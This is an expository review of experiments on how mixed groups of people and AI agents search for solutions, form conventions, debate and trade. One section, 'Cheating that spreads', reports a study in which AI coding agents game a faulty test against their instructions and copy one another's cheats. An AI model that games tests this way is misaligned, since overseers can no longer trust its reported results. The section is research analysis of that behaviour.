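In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had groups of people search for high-scoring numbers by guessing. Players saw their own scores and those of their neighbours, and the researchers varied who was connected to whom. When the scores had a single peak, groups in which everyone saw everyone else's scores found it fastest, as Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2005) had reported in a conference paper of the same name. On harder problems, "small-world" groups, which have tight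 clusters of neighbours and a few links between distant members, did better. Goldstone explained in an announcement on Newswise that separate cliques can pursue different answers, so the group as a whole searches more of the possible solutions. In a fully connected group, everyone sees the first good score at once and may move to that peak before anyone has found a higher one.

The pattern has exceptions. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported in 2012 that well-connected groups did better even on a problem that should have favoured poorly connected ones. How members copy also matters. Hemmatian and colleagues cite work by Barkoczi and Galesic in which dense networks did best when members followed the majority, a rule that preserves variety for longer than copying the top scorer. They also cite evidence that a group whose members first search alone and add connections gradually can do better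 than it would with any fixed set of connections.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes research from outside the laboratory, on four centuries of recorded games of Go. The variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s, then declined as many small circles of players gave way to a few large ones. Programs that could beat the best professionals arrived only in 2016, and their effect on the variety of openings was modest and brief. If work in a field becomes more uniform after AI arrives, better communication among people may be part of the reason.

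### Bots that act partly at random

A group stuck on a mediocre solution that no small change improves needs someone to make things worse for a while. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether very simple bots could do this. In each of 230 games, a network of 20 players had five minutes to choose among three colours so that no two neighbours had the same one. Players saw only their neighbours' colours. Groups often reached a state in which two neighbours still clashed but no single player could reduce the number of clashes by switching.

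In most games, three of the 20 players were bots. The bots normally chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but they chose at random 0, 10 or 30 percent of the time, depending on the game. They occupied the best-connected positions, the worst-connected ones or random ones. Of the nine combinations, only 10 percent randomness in the best-connected positions clearly helped. Groups with these bots took a median of 103 seconds to reach a solution, compared with 232 for groups without bots, and 17 of 20 finished in time, compared with 20 of 30. In the same positions, bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes but left groups stuck for longer, while bots with 30 percent randomness disrupted the whole group.

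One success in nine comparisons (*p* = 0.015), each with only 20 games, is fairly weak evidence by itself. It's more convincing because a joint test of all the conditions also found a difference, and because the bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions, where getting stuck is the main danger. The benefit was about the same when the researchers told players that bots were present.

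Youngblood and colleagues describe a different effect in experiments where bots relayed people's guesses to distant parts of a group. The bots sped up easy searches, but this advantage disappeared on hard ones, when people could no longer tell which areas were worth searching. Relay bots in effect make a network denser, so this result would also be expected from Mason and colleagues' experiments.

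### The narrowest connection

Agents built on language models also change how information moves through a group. Hemmatian and colleagues point out that a mixed group has different kinds of links. Two agents can exchange messages quickly and almost without loss. A link between an agent and a person is slower, because people read slowly and have other things to do, and noisier, because people phrase requests vaguely and models sometimes make things up. The agents in an organisation may therefore be much more tightly connected than the organisation chart shows.

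Information theory limits how quickly a connected group can find an answer. If the group is divided into two parts and the answer depends on what both know, the group can't reach it faster than the links between them can carry the necessary information, however quickly each part works. Conductance measures this constraint as the total capacity of the links across the most restrictive division, relative to the size of the smaller part. The time the group needs is inversely proportional to its conductance.

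Suppose five people and ten agents are deciding whether their firm should buy a supplier. Each group has 60 facts that the other needs, so 120 messages must pass between them. The agents exchange 1,000 messages a minute among themselves, and the people exchange 10. Each minute, a person can either read one message from the agents or write one to them, so five messages a minute pass between the groups. These figures are invented.

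| Arrangement | Time for the messages to cross |
|---|---|
| As described | 24 minutes |
| Agents work ten times faster | 24 minutes |
| Twice as many agents, with the same facts | 24 minutes |
| One message in four fails and needs repeating | 32 minutes |
| One person handles all contact with the agents | 120 minutes |
| Agents condense their 60 facts into 12 summaries | 14.4 minutes |

Making the agents faster or adding more of them doesn't help at all. Summaries help, but only because they leave information out, and the people can't tell what is missing unless they go back to the original facts.

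The limit is mathematical, but Hemmatian and colleagues only conjecture that the link between people and agents is usually the tightest in a mixed group and so limits its performance. This seems likely when people have information that the agents lack, but less likely when the agents already have everything they need, because little information has to cross the link. The bottleneck limits speed but not necessarily quality. A slow link might even help on a hard problem, as sparse links between cliques do, by keeping people and agents from settling on the same solution too soon.

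### A word game for people and AI

Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, tested directly whether mixed groups search better. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite". After each guess, they saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word, calculated from the way words are used in a large body of text. An exact match scored about 202, but the researchers didn't tell players the maximum, which gave them a reason to keep searching. Each game was a chain of ten rounds with ten guesses per round, and the player in each round saw the best guess so far and its score.

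The experiment compared four main conditions, with 503 people in total, and added a control that mixed two AI models. People in the mixed chains did not know that some guesses might come from AI.

| Who played the ten rounds | People | Average score | Share of unique guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order | 114 | 87.8 | 0.58 |
| A different person in each round | 210 | Second highest of the four | Between 0.58 and 0.86 |
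| One person throughout | 179 | Third of the four | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout | 0 | 65.3 | 0.37 |
| Control: Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | 0 | 72.8 | 0.37 |

The mixed chains had a better average score than people alone or AI alone, which is synergy by that measure. But the score averages the best guess of every round, so groups that improve early do better on it. The mixed chains led in the early and middle rounds, and the AI chains stopped improving after the fifth. Chains of people improved sharply in rounds seven and eight and had caught up with the mixed chains by rounds nine and ten, so the mixed chains were faster but didn't end up with better answers. An organisation with time for only three rounds would have good reason to prefer a mixed chain. With time for ten, it would get equally good answers from people alone, though the mixed chain needed only about half as much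 human work.

The players' methods explain the difference. Li and colleagues had another model classify how each round's guesses related to the hint. In the AI-only chains, guesses stayed close to the hint in 99 percent of rounds, even when the hint was poor. People moved away from bad hints and stayed near good ones. In the mixed chains, the AI scored considerably better than in AI-only chains, while people scored about the same as in human-only chains. Most of the gain thus came from human guesses that led the AI away from poor ones.

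Raising the AI's randomness setting made its guesses slightly more varied but no better. People in this game explored more when the hint was poor, rather than at random. Giving the AI the whole history of guesses, or written advice from the previous player, didn't help either. These last two results limit the bottleneck argument, because more information made no difference to AI players that stayed near the hint regardless.

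Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, inexpensive model from mid-2025, and today's best models may search quite differently. It also kept no memory between rounds beyond the hint, so it was not a persistent agent. The score of 65.3 is therefore little evidence about current AI. The finding that a second kind of searcher can get the first one unstuck is likely to hold up longer. The control with two models supports it, since Gemini and GPT-5.1 did better together than either did alone, but their score of 72.8 was less than halfway from the AI-only score to that of the mixed chains.

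Models can also overcorrect. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and models in a game where the numbers chosen by 2 to 17 players must add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate, and they learn only how far off the total is. If the total is 30 too low and three players each add 30, they overshoot by 60. On average, human groups corrected about three quarters of the gap, while groups of models changed the total by almost 40 percent more than needed. In the largest groups, 19 percent of the people kept the same number for a whole game and left the adjusting to others, which no model did. In a version where players learned only whether the total was too high or too low, several models did better than people in small groups.

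These models are also old now. They moved too little in one game and too much in the other. In both games, people adjusted their behaviour to how close the group was to the answer, but the models did so very little.

### Variety over repeated rounds

Fiction and design have no hidden target, and variety is valuable in itself. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) studied how variety changes over time. They arranged participants in five-by-five grids and started everyone with the same short story, about a man named John whose cat is playing with his lost key. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. The participants were 879 people and OpenAI's model GPT-4o, in grids of only people, only AI, or half of each.

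The AI grids began with the most varied stories, measured by how few words the stories shared, but became less varied over the rounds. The mixed grids began with about as little variety as the human ones and finished with the most. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, while the AI dropped them and drifted towards dreams and outer space. In the mixed grids, new material from the AI could build on characters that people had kept.

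Separate raters, who didn't know the source of each story, gave the AI stories an average of 3.6 out of 5 for creativity, the human stories 2.5 and the mixed grids' stories 2.3. Mixed networks did better in a larger experiment of the same kind, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, which had 1,363 people and 7,865 AI participants. They combined high creativity with the greatest variety, and the people in them wrote more varied stories than people who interacted only with other people. Networks that mixed GPT and Claude had part of the benefit, much like the two-model control in the word game.

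People and AI swapped roles between the two experiments. In the word game, people explored while the AI did not. In the story experiment, the AI introduced new material and people provided continuity. "People explore and machines exploit" is therefore a poor rule for assigning roles. Hemmatian and colleagues mistakenly describe people as the source of novelty in the story experiment.

People don't always write less varied stories than AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing? (2026)* had chains of writers draft and revise stories from prompts. Human chains produced much more varied stories than AI chains, though less highly rated ones. Between the first draft and the second revision, the variety of the human chains' stories fell by 0.11, while that of the AI chains' stories rose by 0.02. The small rise suggests that AI stories don't always become less varied over repeated rounds.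 In the earlier experiment, everyone had to elaborate on the same story, which may have kept people close to it. Finding out whether AI will make a publisher's or a laboratory's output more uniform therefore requires testing the actual task over several rounds.

A strategy introduced by AI agents can also stay in use among people after the agents are gone. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which the first generation of players included three trained AI agents. These agents used a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people discovered alone. The strategy spread to the human players and persisted through four later all-human generations.

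### Learning from an argument

Players in the word game could use a score to judge whether a new idea was better, but members of an institution often have only each other's arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether such arguments correct mistaken beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technical development that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each made three arguments of up to 100 words. A judge chose between the two statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

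The study used 100 pairs of statements and 507 human judges in five versions of the experiment. About half the judges in each version began with a false general belief about the topic. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. The study also used AI models as judges.

| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically clear change |
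|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People corrected themselves during the debate, but their accuracy afterwards was still modest. The first row is consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and 53 is not clearly better than guessing.

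The second half of the title is too strong. Most of the company-built models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. When the researchers instructed models to adopt a true or false belief so that they too began near 50 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o to 60.9, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Those instructions may also have made the models less likely to change their answers. A fairer summary is that debate helped people and some models, and harmed at least one very small model.

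Debate helped judges, while in the word game the AI benefited from contact with people and people gained almost nothing from the AI. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A judge choosing between two statements has nothing to search for, so a wider search can't help. Debate gives the judge a second option with a case for it, whereas the single adviser offered only one and produced no improvement. The benefit of debate is consistent with the advantage of separate cliques on hard problems, since in both cases an alternative survives long enough for people to consider it.

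Panels of seven AI judges built on different models became more accurate after discussing the debate, rising from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Panels built on a single model did not improve, and the difference between the two kinds was clear. The diverse panels also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Discussion did not make human judges more accurate (63.0 percent before and 62.2 after). Since they had all seen the same arguments, the most accurate procedure for people was a weighted vote by judges who had not discussed the debate.

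Mixing people and AI isn't enough by itself to improve results. When a person discussed the debate with two AI models, the human judges' accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a change that chance could easily produce. The discussions gave the judges little that they hadn't already read. In the word game, the mixture helped because each kind of player got past a different obstacle.

### How much AI, and how fast

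Youngblood and colleagues conclude that a mixed group's success depends on which members it has, in what proportions and how they are connected. The experiments support the claims about members and connections better than the claim about proportions. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that performance follows an inverted U as the share of AI grows, with a few well-placed agents helping a human group but performance falling once people are in the minority and lose trust and shared understanding. They base the predicted rise on experiments with simple bots and the predicted fall on research about trust in teams, and results from such different tasks don't establish a single curve.

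In Li and colleagues' experiment, chains with about half AI had higher average scores than chains with no AI or only AI. By contrast, creativity ratings in Shiiku and colleagues' experiment were lowest in the half-AI grids and highest in the all-AI grids. Neither experiment tried any other proportion. Finding the best share would require running the same task with perhaps 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent AI, and the result would probably change with the task and with each new model.

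Hemmatian and colleagues also conjecture that mixed groups will gradually adopt the agents' pace unless they build in pauses long enough for people. Agents can exchange thousands of messages and settle on an answer before people have started to explore. A pause would give people time to suggest alternatives, much as adding connections gradually helps a human group with a hard problem.

None of these experiments could have detected that drift, because all of them made the machines work at a human pace. The word game and the story grids made everyone take turns, and Shirado and Christakis had their bots act every 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time. A proper test would let agents act at their own speed in some groups and make them wait in others. Waiting has a drawback, since the mixed chains' main advantage in the word game was speed. If the conjecture is right, pauses should help on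 hard problems and only waste time on easy ones, but an institution often doesn't know beforehand whether a problem is hard.

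## How agents change what a group comes to agree on

Groups also have to settle questions that have no correct answer, such as what to call a new product or which file format to use. They often do so by convention, a shared way of speaking or acting that people follow because others do. A convention can form without anyone deciding on it, even among people who only deal with one another in pairs. Once it has formed, anyone who departs from it alone is worse off.

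### How a minority overturns a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues created conventions among strangers and then tried to overturn them. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random, and both partners saw the same face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice, didn't know the group's size and had no incentive to reach agreement across the group. Every group still settled quickly on one name, because a name that had just matched was the best guess for the next partner.

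The researchers then added confederates who used the same new name in every round, whatever their partners did. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 percent of the group, and by the end an average of 6 percent of the other players had adopted the new name. In the other five groups, they made up 25 to 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, one more confederate was enough to produce the higher rate of adoption.

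A minority can win because its members never switch. Ordinary players go by their recent encounters, about a dozen in this experiment, so a player who happens to meet several confederates may switch and then pass the new name on. The researchers stress that 25 percent is not a universal threshold. In their model, longer memories raise it, though it stays well below half. Outside the laboratory, people may also be attached to the old convention for its own sake.

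### A bias that no agent starts with

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the same kind of game. Each population was 24 copies of one model. The agents chose among ten letters, earned points for matching their partner and could see their last five encounters. With all four models, each population settled on a single letter, and with three of them it did so within about 15 rounds. Some letters won far more often than others, even though any letter would have worked equally well.

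To find out why, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose M 50.8 percent of the time, indistinguishable from an even split, but populations of these agents tended to settle on M. The cause was how agents reacted to failure. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85 percent of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose M 56 percent of the time. From then on, they met partners who chose M more often, succeeded with M more often, and almost always kept a letter that had just succeeded.

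The agents had no opening preference, but each leaned towards M after certain histories. The researchers found this by giving those histories to single agents. Asking an agent one question from a fresh start would not reveal this bias.

The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. In populations of Llama 3 agents, 2 percent was enough to overturn the weaker of two conventions, while in Llama 2 populations it took 67 percent to overturn the stronger one. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures matter little now, but they do not support the idea of a general threshold for agents.

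Populations of agents built from the same model and doing the same task can reach opposite outcomes only because one is bigger, according to Quadir's announcement of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) for City St George's, University of London. An institution that tests 20 agents may therefore learn little about how 2,000 would behave.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

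In the naming games, agents met in pairs. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026), one agent at a time saw a list of all the others' current labels and chose again. Half the agents had begun with one meaningless label, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". They had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

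One formula described nearly all of the ten models that the researchers tested. Count one label as +1 and the other as −1, and let *m* be the average, so that a 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2. The probability that an agent chooses the first label is then

*P*(*m*) = ½ × (tanh(*βm*) + 1)

where tanh is a standard S-shaped curve and *β*, the "majority force", differs between models. If *β* is 3, an agent facing a 60–40 split joins the larger side 77 percent of the time, so the majority grows. If *β* is 0.5, the agent joins it only 55 percent of the time. That is less than the 60 percent the majority already has, so the majority shrinks. The dividing line is a *β* of 1.

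Complete agreement takes a stronger force. Even when a group is unanimous, each agent picks the other label with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents has about *N* × *e*^(−2*β*) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one only if *β* is greater than half the natural logarithm of *N*. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, which limits how large a group can be and still agree. An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The cause of the weakening is unsettled. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception,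 because agents recognised a strong majority in a list of any length but misread a slim one in a long list. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no comparable decline when they gave the models simple counting tasks.

They compare these limits with the roughly 200 relationships that a person can supposedly maintain. The comparison is weak, since maintaining a relationship is much harder than reading a tally and copying the larger side. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place". The formula also depended on the options having meaningless labels. When they were "yes" and "no", the models were strongly biased towards "yes" and the formula no longer fitted.

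### People and agents describe a shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people and AI agents in groups of 24. Everyone looked at the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces, and described it in one English sentence. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired participants at random and showed them each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. A higher score meant more money. The people knew that a partner might be an AI agent but not how many agents there were, if any. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can read images.

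The last column shows how similar the group's sentences were in the final round, where 1 would mean identical.

| Share of agents | Agents | People | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but they differed in whether the agents or the people changed their descriptions more. With 3 agents, the agents moved further towards the people's opening descriptions than the people moved towards theirs, although three agents are too few to rule out chance. With 8 or more, the people moved further. The groups in between had two competing ways of describing the figure, and neither prevailed within 40 rounds.

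Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the agents' influence. Copies of one model produce similar sentences, so the agents' descriptions were already alike before anyone had interacted, while people's varied widely. The agents also changed their wording less over the 40 rounds. People borrowed more from their partners in the first half of the game, so their descriptions became more like the agents'. In effect, the agents acted like the confederates in Centola and colleagues' study, although nobody had told them to stick to their wording.

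The study's best-known figure, 60.7 percent, is a score for how much agents contributed per head to the final words when they made up a third of the group. Chen and colleagues write that the agents contributed 60.7 percent of the final words, which is easy to misread as a share. The paper's formula takes the words that lasted to the end, counts who used them in the first rounds after they appeared, and corrects for the number of agents and people, so that 50 percent means equal contributions per head. A score of 60.7 percent corresponds to agents making roughly 44 percent of those early uses, which is more than their third of the membership but not a majority. On a matching score for ideas, based on clusters of similar descriptions, the same agents reached only about 36 percent. With 18 agents in the group, the score for ideas was 100 percent.

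The researchers then varied the agents' behaviour while keeping their share at a third:

- Agents with instructions to keep their wording stable reduced agreement by a further 10 percent. The ratio of their ideas score to their wording score more than doubled, from 0.6 to 1.3.
- Agents with instructions to imitate their partners left agreement about where it was, and the ratio fell to 0.34.
- Agents running on a much smaller version of the model could not keep their wording consistent. Agreement rose to 0.73, and the ratio fell to 0.46.

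Stubborn agents gained influence in a way that harmed the group. The people agreed more easily when a weaker model replaced the original one.

The content of the agreement changed too. The group with 3 agents ended with descriptions that used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 ended with "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a description likened the figure to something real, the first group averaged 0.80 and the second 0.05. The second group's descriptions included no actions. Earlier research on such games suggests that a compact comparison is easier to remember and reuse than a list of parts, so the second group may have agreed on the less useful description.

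These results come from one figure, one family of models and, judging by the numbers of participants, one group per condition. Most of the paper's statistical tests treat the members of a group as separate observations, but members influence one another, so the results look more certain than they are. The dip in the middle is the best-supported result, because it appeared with 8 agents and with 12, and again in both groups whose 8 agents had special instructions. The rise with 3 agents is a small difference between two groups and might reverse in a repeat. Only six people took part in the group with 18 agents. Chen and colleagues suggest an intermediate share of agents for brainstorming, to delay premature agreement, but they measured only how alike the sentences were, not whether the disagreement was productive.

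### Opinions about red meat

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) examined how groups answer the question of whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. People have views on this question, unlike on a tangram, which has no political or practical stakes. The experiment used the same kind of five-by-five grid as the story experiment but filled it with statements, slightly more of which supported one answer than the other. In each of eight rounds, participants picked the neighbouring statement that the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it to reflect the group's view. Each group was made up of people, agents running the model Grok 4 Fast, or half of each. Another model then classified each statement as yes, no or neutral.

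Opinions ended furthest apart in the human grid, with a variance of 0.45, compared with 0.36 on average in the Grok grids and 0.20 in the mixed grid. Neighbours also agreed most in the mixed grid. The human and mixed grids each ran only once, so these results are weak evidence that agents help people find common ground. The Grok grids ran 21 times, and the margin of error for their average implies that single runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3. If human and mixed grids vary as much, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.45 and 0.20. Gaubert and colleagues call their results preliminary and present the method as their main contribution.

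The instructions had a clearer effect. Across 21 runs of each kind, the final variance averaged 0.57 when Grok agents had to give their own opinion and 0.36 when they had to give the group's likely view. An operator can therefore make a population of agents more or less agreeable by changing wording that other participants never see. The design can't show that anyone changed their mind, because each person contributed only once and was asked about the group's view.

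### Cheating that spreads

Habits that break an institution's rules can spread in much the same way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents and no people. The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and failed correct code. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test accepted.

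In Vaid's study, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", copied it. The label signals whether the cheat is allowed, but the code beside it still shows agents how to pass the test. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them, though Vaid didn't compare the two.

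Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds, but stayed at 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. When a cheat had been labelled as accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label. A warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18, while a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

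The habit of cheating did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 percent, and in the large networks nobody cheated on the second problem. Persistent agents may therefore retain bad habits in memory along with useful experience. Behavior also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

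This kind of cheating is not strictly a convention, because the cheat passes the test whether or not anyone else uses it. Agents learned from others that it worked and that the system allowed it. People may respond similarly to seeing a rule broken without consequences, but Vaid's results don't show how a mixed team would behave. Agent-only platforms such as Moltbook are an obvious place to look for such effects outside the laboratory, but their cause would be hard to identify there. Agents may post alike because they imitate one another, run on the same model or have similar instructions from their operators.

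### Whether people resist machine partners

Agents would have less effect on what a mixed group agrees on if people discounted whatever came from a machine. There is good evidence of such resistance in games of cooperation. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which 698 participants played at least 50 rounds each. They cooperated 46 percent of the time with undisclosed bots and 41 percent of the time with people. Cooperation with bots fell by about ten percentage points when participants knew they were playing a bot, which eliminated the bots' advantage.

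Experience didn't reduce the prejudice. Participants treated supposed bots and supposed people about equally in the first round, but became less cooperative towards the supposed bots in the second, even if the partner had just cooperated, and remained so until the end. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made no difference. Yasseri and colleagues cite later work in which people felt less guilt about exploiting a machine, which suggests that people can recognise a cooperative partner without feeling that they owe it anything. They also cite experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias, and institutions can introduce those more easily than they can change how people feel.

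Resistance was weaker in the tangram game. Afterwards, people reviewed some of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI agent, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Their ratings were about half a point lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was AI. This gap may overstate the prejudice, since disliking a description may lead someone to guess that an AI wrote it. Ratings were higher for descriptions close to what the rest of the group was saying, and when agents form most of the group, their descriptions sound normal. In the group with 18 agents and six people, people were more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI than those they attributed to people. This finding is very tentative because so few people were involved.

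Chen and colleagues argue that hiding which members are agents removes a protection, because people can't resist an influence they don't recognise. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues treat the same resistance as a drawback. Each view is right for the game it concerns, because distrust of a cooperative bot leaves both sides worse off in the prisoner's dilemma, while some reluctance to copy machines helps people keep a say in the result when a group is choosing its own vocabulary. None of the experiments covered here labelled the agents in a mixed group that was forming a convention, so it is unknown whether disclosure would have kept the rabbit in the description.

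### What agreement is worth as evidence

Agreement is much weaker evidence that a group is right when its members could see one another's answers. Suppose 510 of 1,000 agents favour a proposal and 490 oppose it, and the agents then follow the majority until all 1,000 are in favour. The unanimous vote reflects no more information about the proposal than the 510 to 490 split did.

Such a group can agree unanimously and still be wrong. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026), an AlphaGalileo press release about De Marzo and colleagues' work, describes a follow-up study in which agents that behaved well individually agreed completely on wrong decisions. In Vaid's teams, nearly everyone who saw an accepted cheat eventually submitted code that the rules forbade. The mixed grid in the red-meat experiment became less polarised partly because every statement on the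 "no" side disappeared. The measure of polarisation would have fallen equally if the "yes" side had disappeared instead.

Agreement also doesn't show that members approve of the result. People in the tangram group with 18 agents were less happy with the final description than people in the group with 3, although the two groups' sentences matched about equally well. An institution that wants to know what its members think, or how much evidence their agreement provides, needs to collect their answers before they see anyone else's and record both that first count and the final one.

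## Markets in which software agents trade and bargain

Agents that copy one another's visible choices can all come to agree without learning anything. Traders also watch what others do, through the public price, but the price can still become more accurate as they trade. This is because a trader can make money by acting on information the price doesn't yet reflect, but has little to gain from merely following the price.

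### How a price gathers what traders know

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents corresponds roughly to a market estimate of 70 percent. The simplest kind to analyse has an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, raises the price when someone buys and lowers it when someone sells. Under one common formula, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* earns an amount proportional to ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and to ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, and one of these is always a loss. The trader's expected profit is highest when *q* equals the trader's own estimate of the probability, so a trader who wants to make money reveals that estimate by trading.

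Suppose a contract pays out if a bridge opens on time. Everyone starts out putting the chance of that at 50 percent, and then three traders each privately learn one clue. Each clue is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others.

1. The first trader's clue is good, so she buys until the price is 70 cents.
2. The second sees the rise and infers that the first had a good clue. His own is good too. Two good clues justify 84 percent, so he buys until the price is 84 cents.
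3. The third has a bad clue, which cancels one of the good ones. She sells until the price is back at 70 cents.

The price matches the 70 percent estimate that someone who knew all three clues would make, although no trader has disclosed a clue. This result depends on the traders having different information. If all three had seen the same clue, the second and third would have had nothing to add. They also need a reason to trade and the money to do it, or the price would have stopped at 84 cents. Finally, they have to interpret the price correctly. If each had ignored the price and traded on a single clue, the third would have pushed it down to 30 cents, and it would no longer have reflected the first two clues.

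Economists have proved that nobody trades in a market made up entirely of such careful traders if they are all rational and start from the same beliefs, because an offer to sell is a sign that the seller knows something bad. Informed traders therefore need less informed ones to trade with.

### Ten agents with one estimate

Now suppose the traders are ten agents with different owners, and all of them ask the same language model whether the bridge will open on time. The model's answer is 70 percent each time, based on one good clue. The first agent buys until the price is 70 cents. If the second treats the price as another trader's evidence and the model's answer as its own, it counts the clue twice and buys until the price is 84 cents. Reasoning the same way, the third pushes the price to 93 cents, the fifth to almost 99, and the tenth to 99.98. Anyone watching the market would see ten separate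 accounts push the price to near certainty, although the bridge still has a 70 percent chance of opening on time.

Agents that ignore the price and trade only on the model's answer do a different kind of damage. If an engineer who knows that the steel is late sells until the price is 10 cents, the next agent buys until it is back at 70. The engineer can sell again, and will profit if the bridge is late, but until she does, the public price does not reflect what she knows.

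Real agents are not perfect copies. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. That implies an error correlation of about 0.68 by the formula for the effective number of judges. If the ten agents' clues about the bridge overlapped as much and all pointed to "yes", they would justify a price of roughly 77 cents.

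Choosing models from different companies may not do much to make their trading less alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), seven language models each responded to 64 market scenarios. Trading corrects prices when it responds to the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value. The researchers removed this part of each model's trading and measured how similar the rest was. It was more similar among more capable models, but sharing a developer made no detectable difference. With only 21 pairs of models to compare, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the developer.

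### AI traders in an experiment

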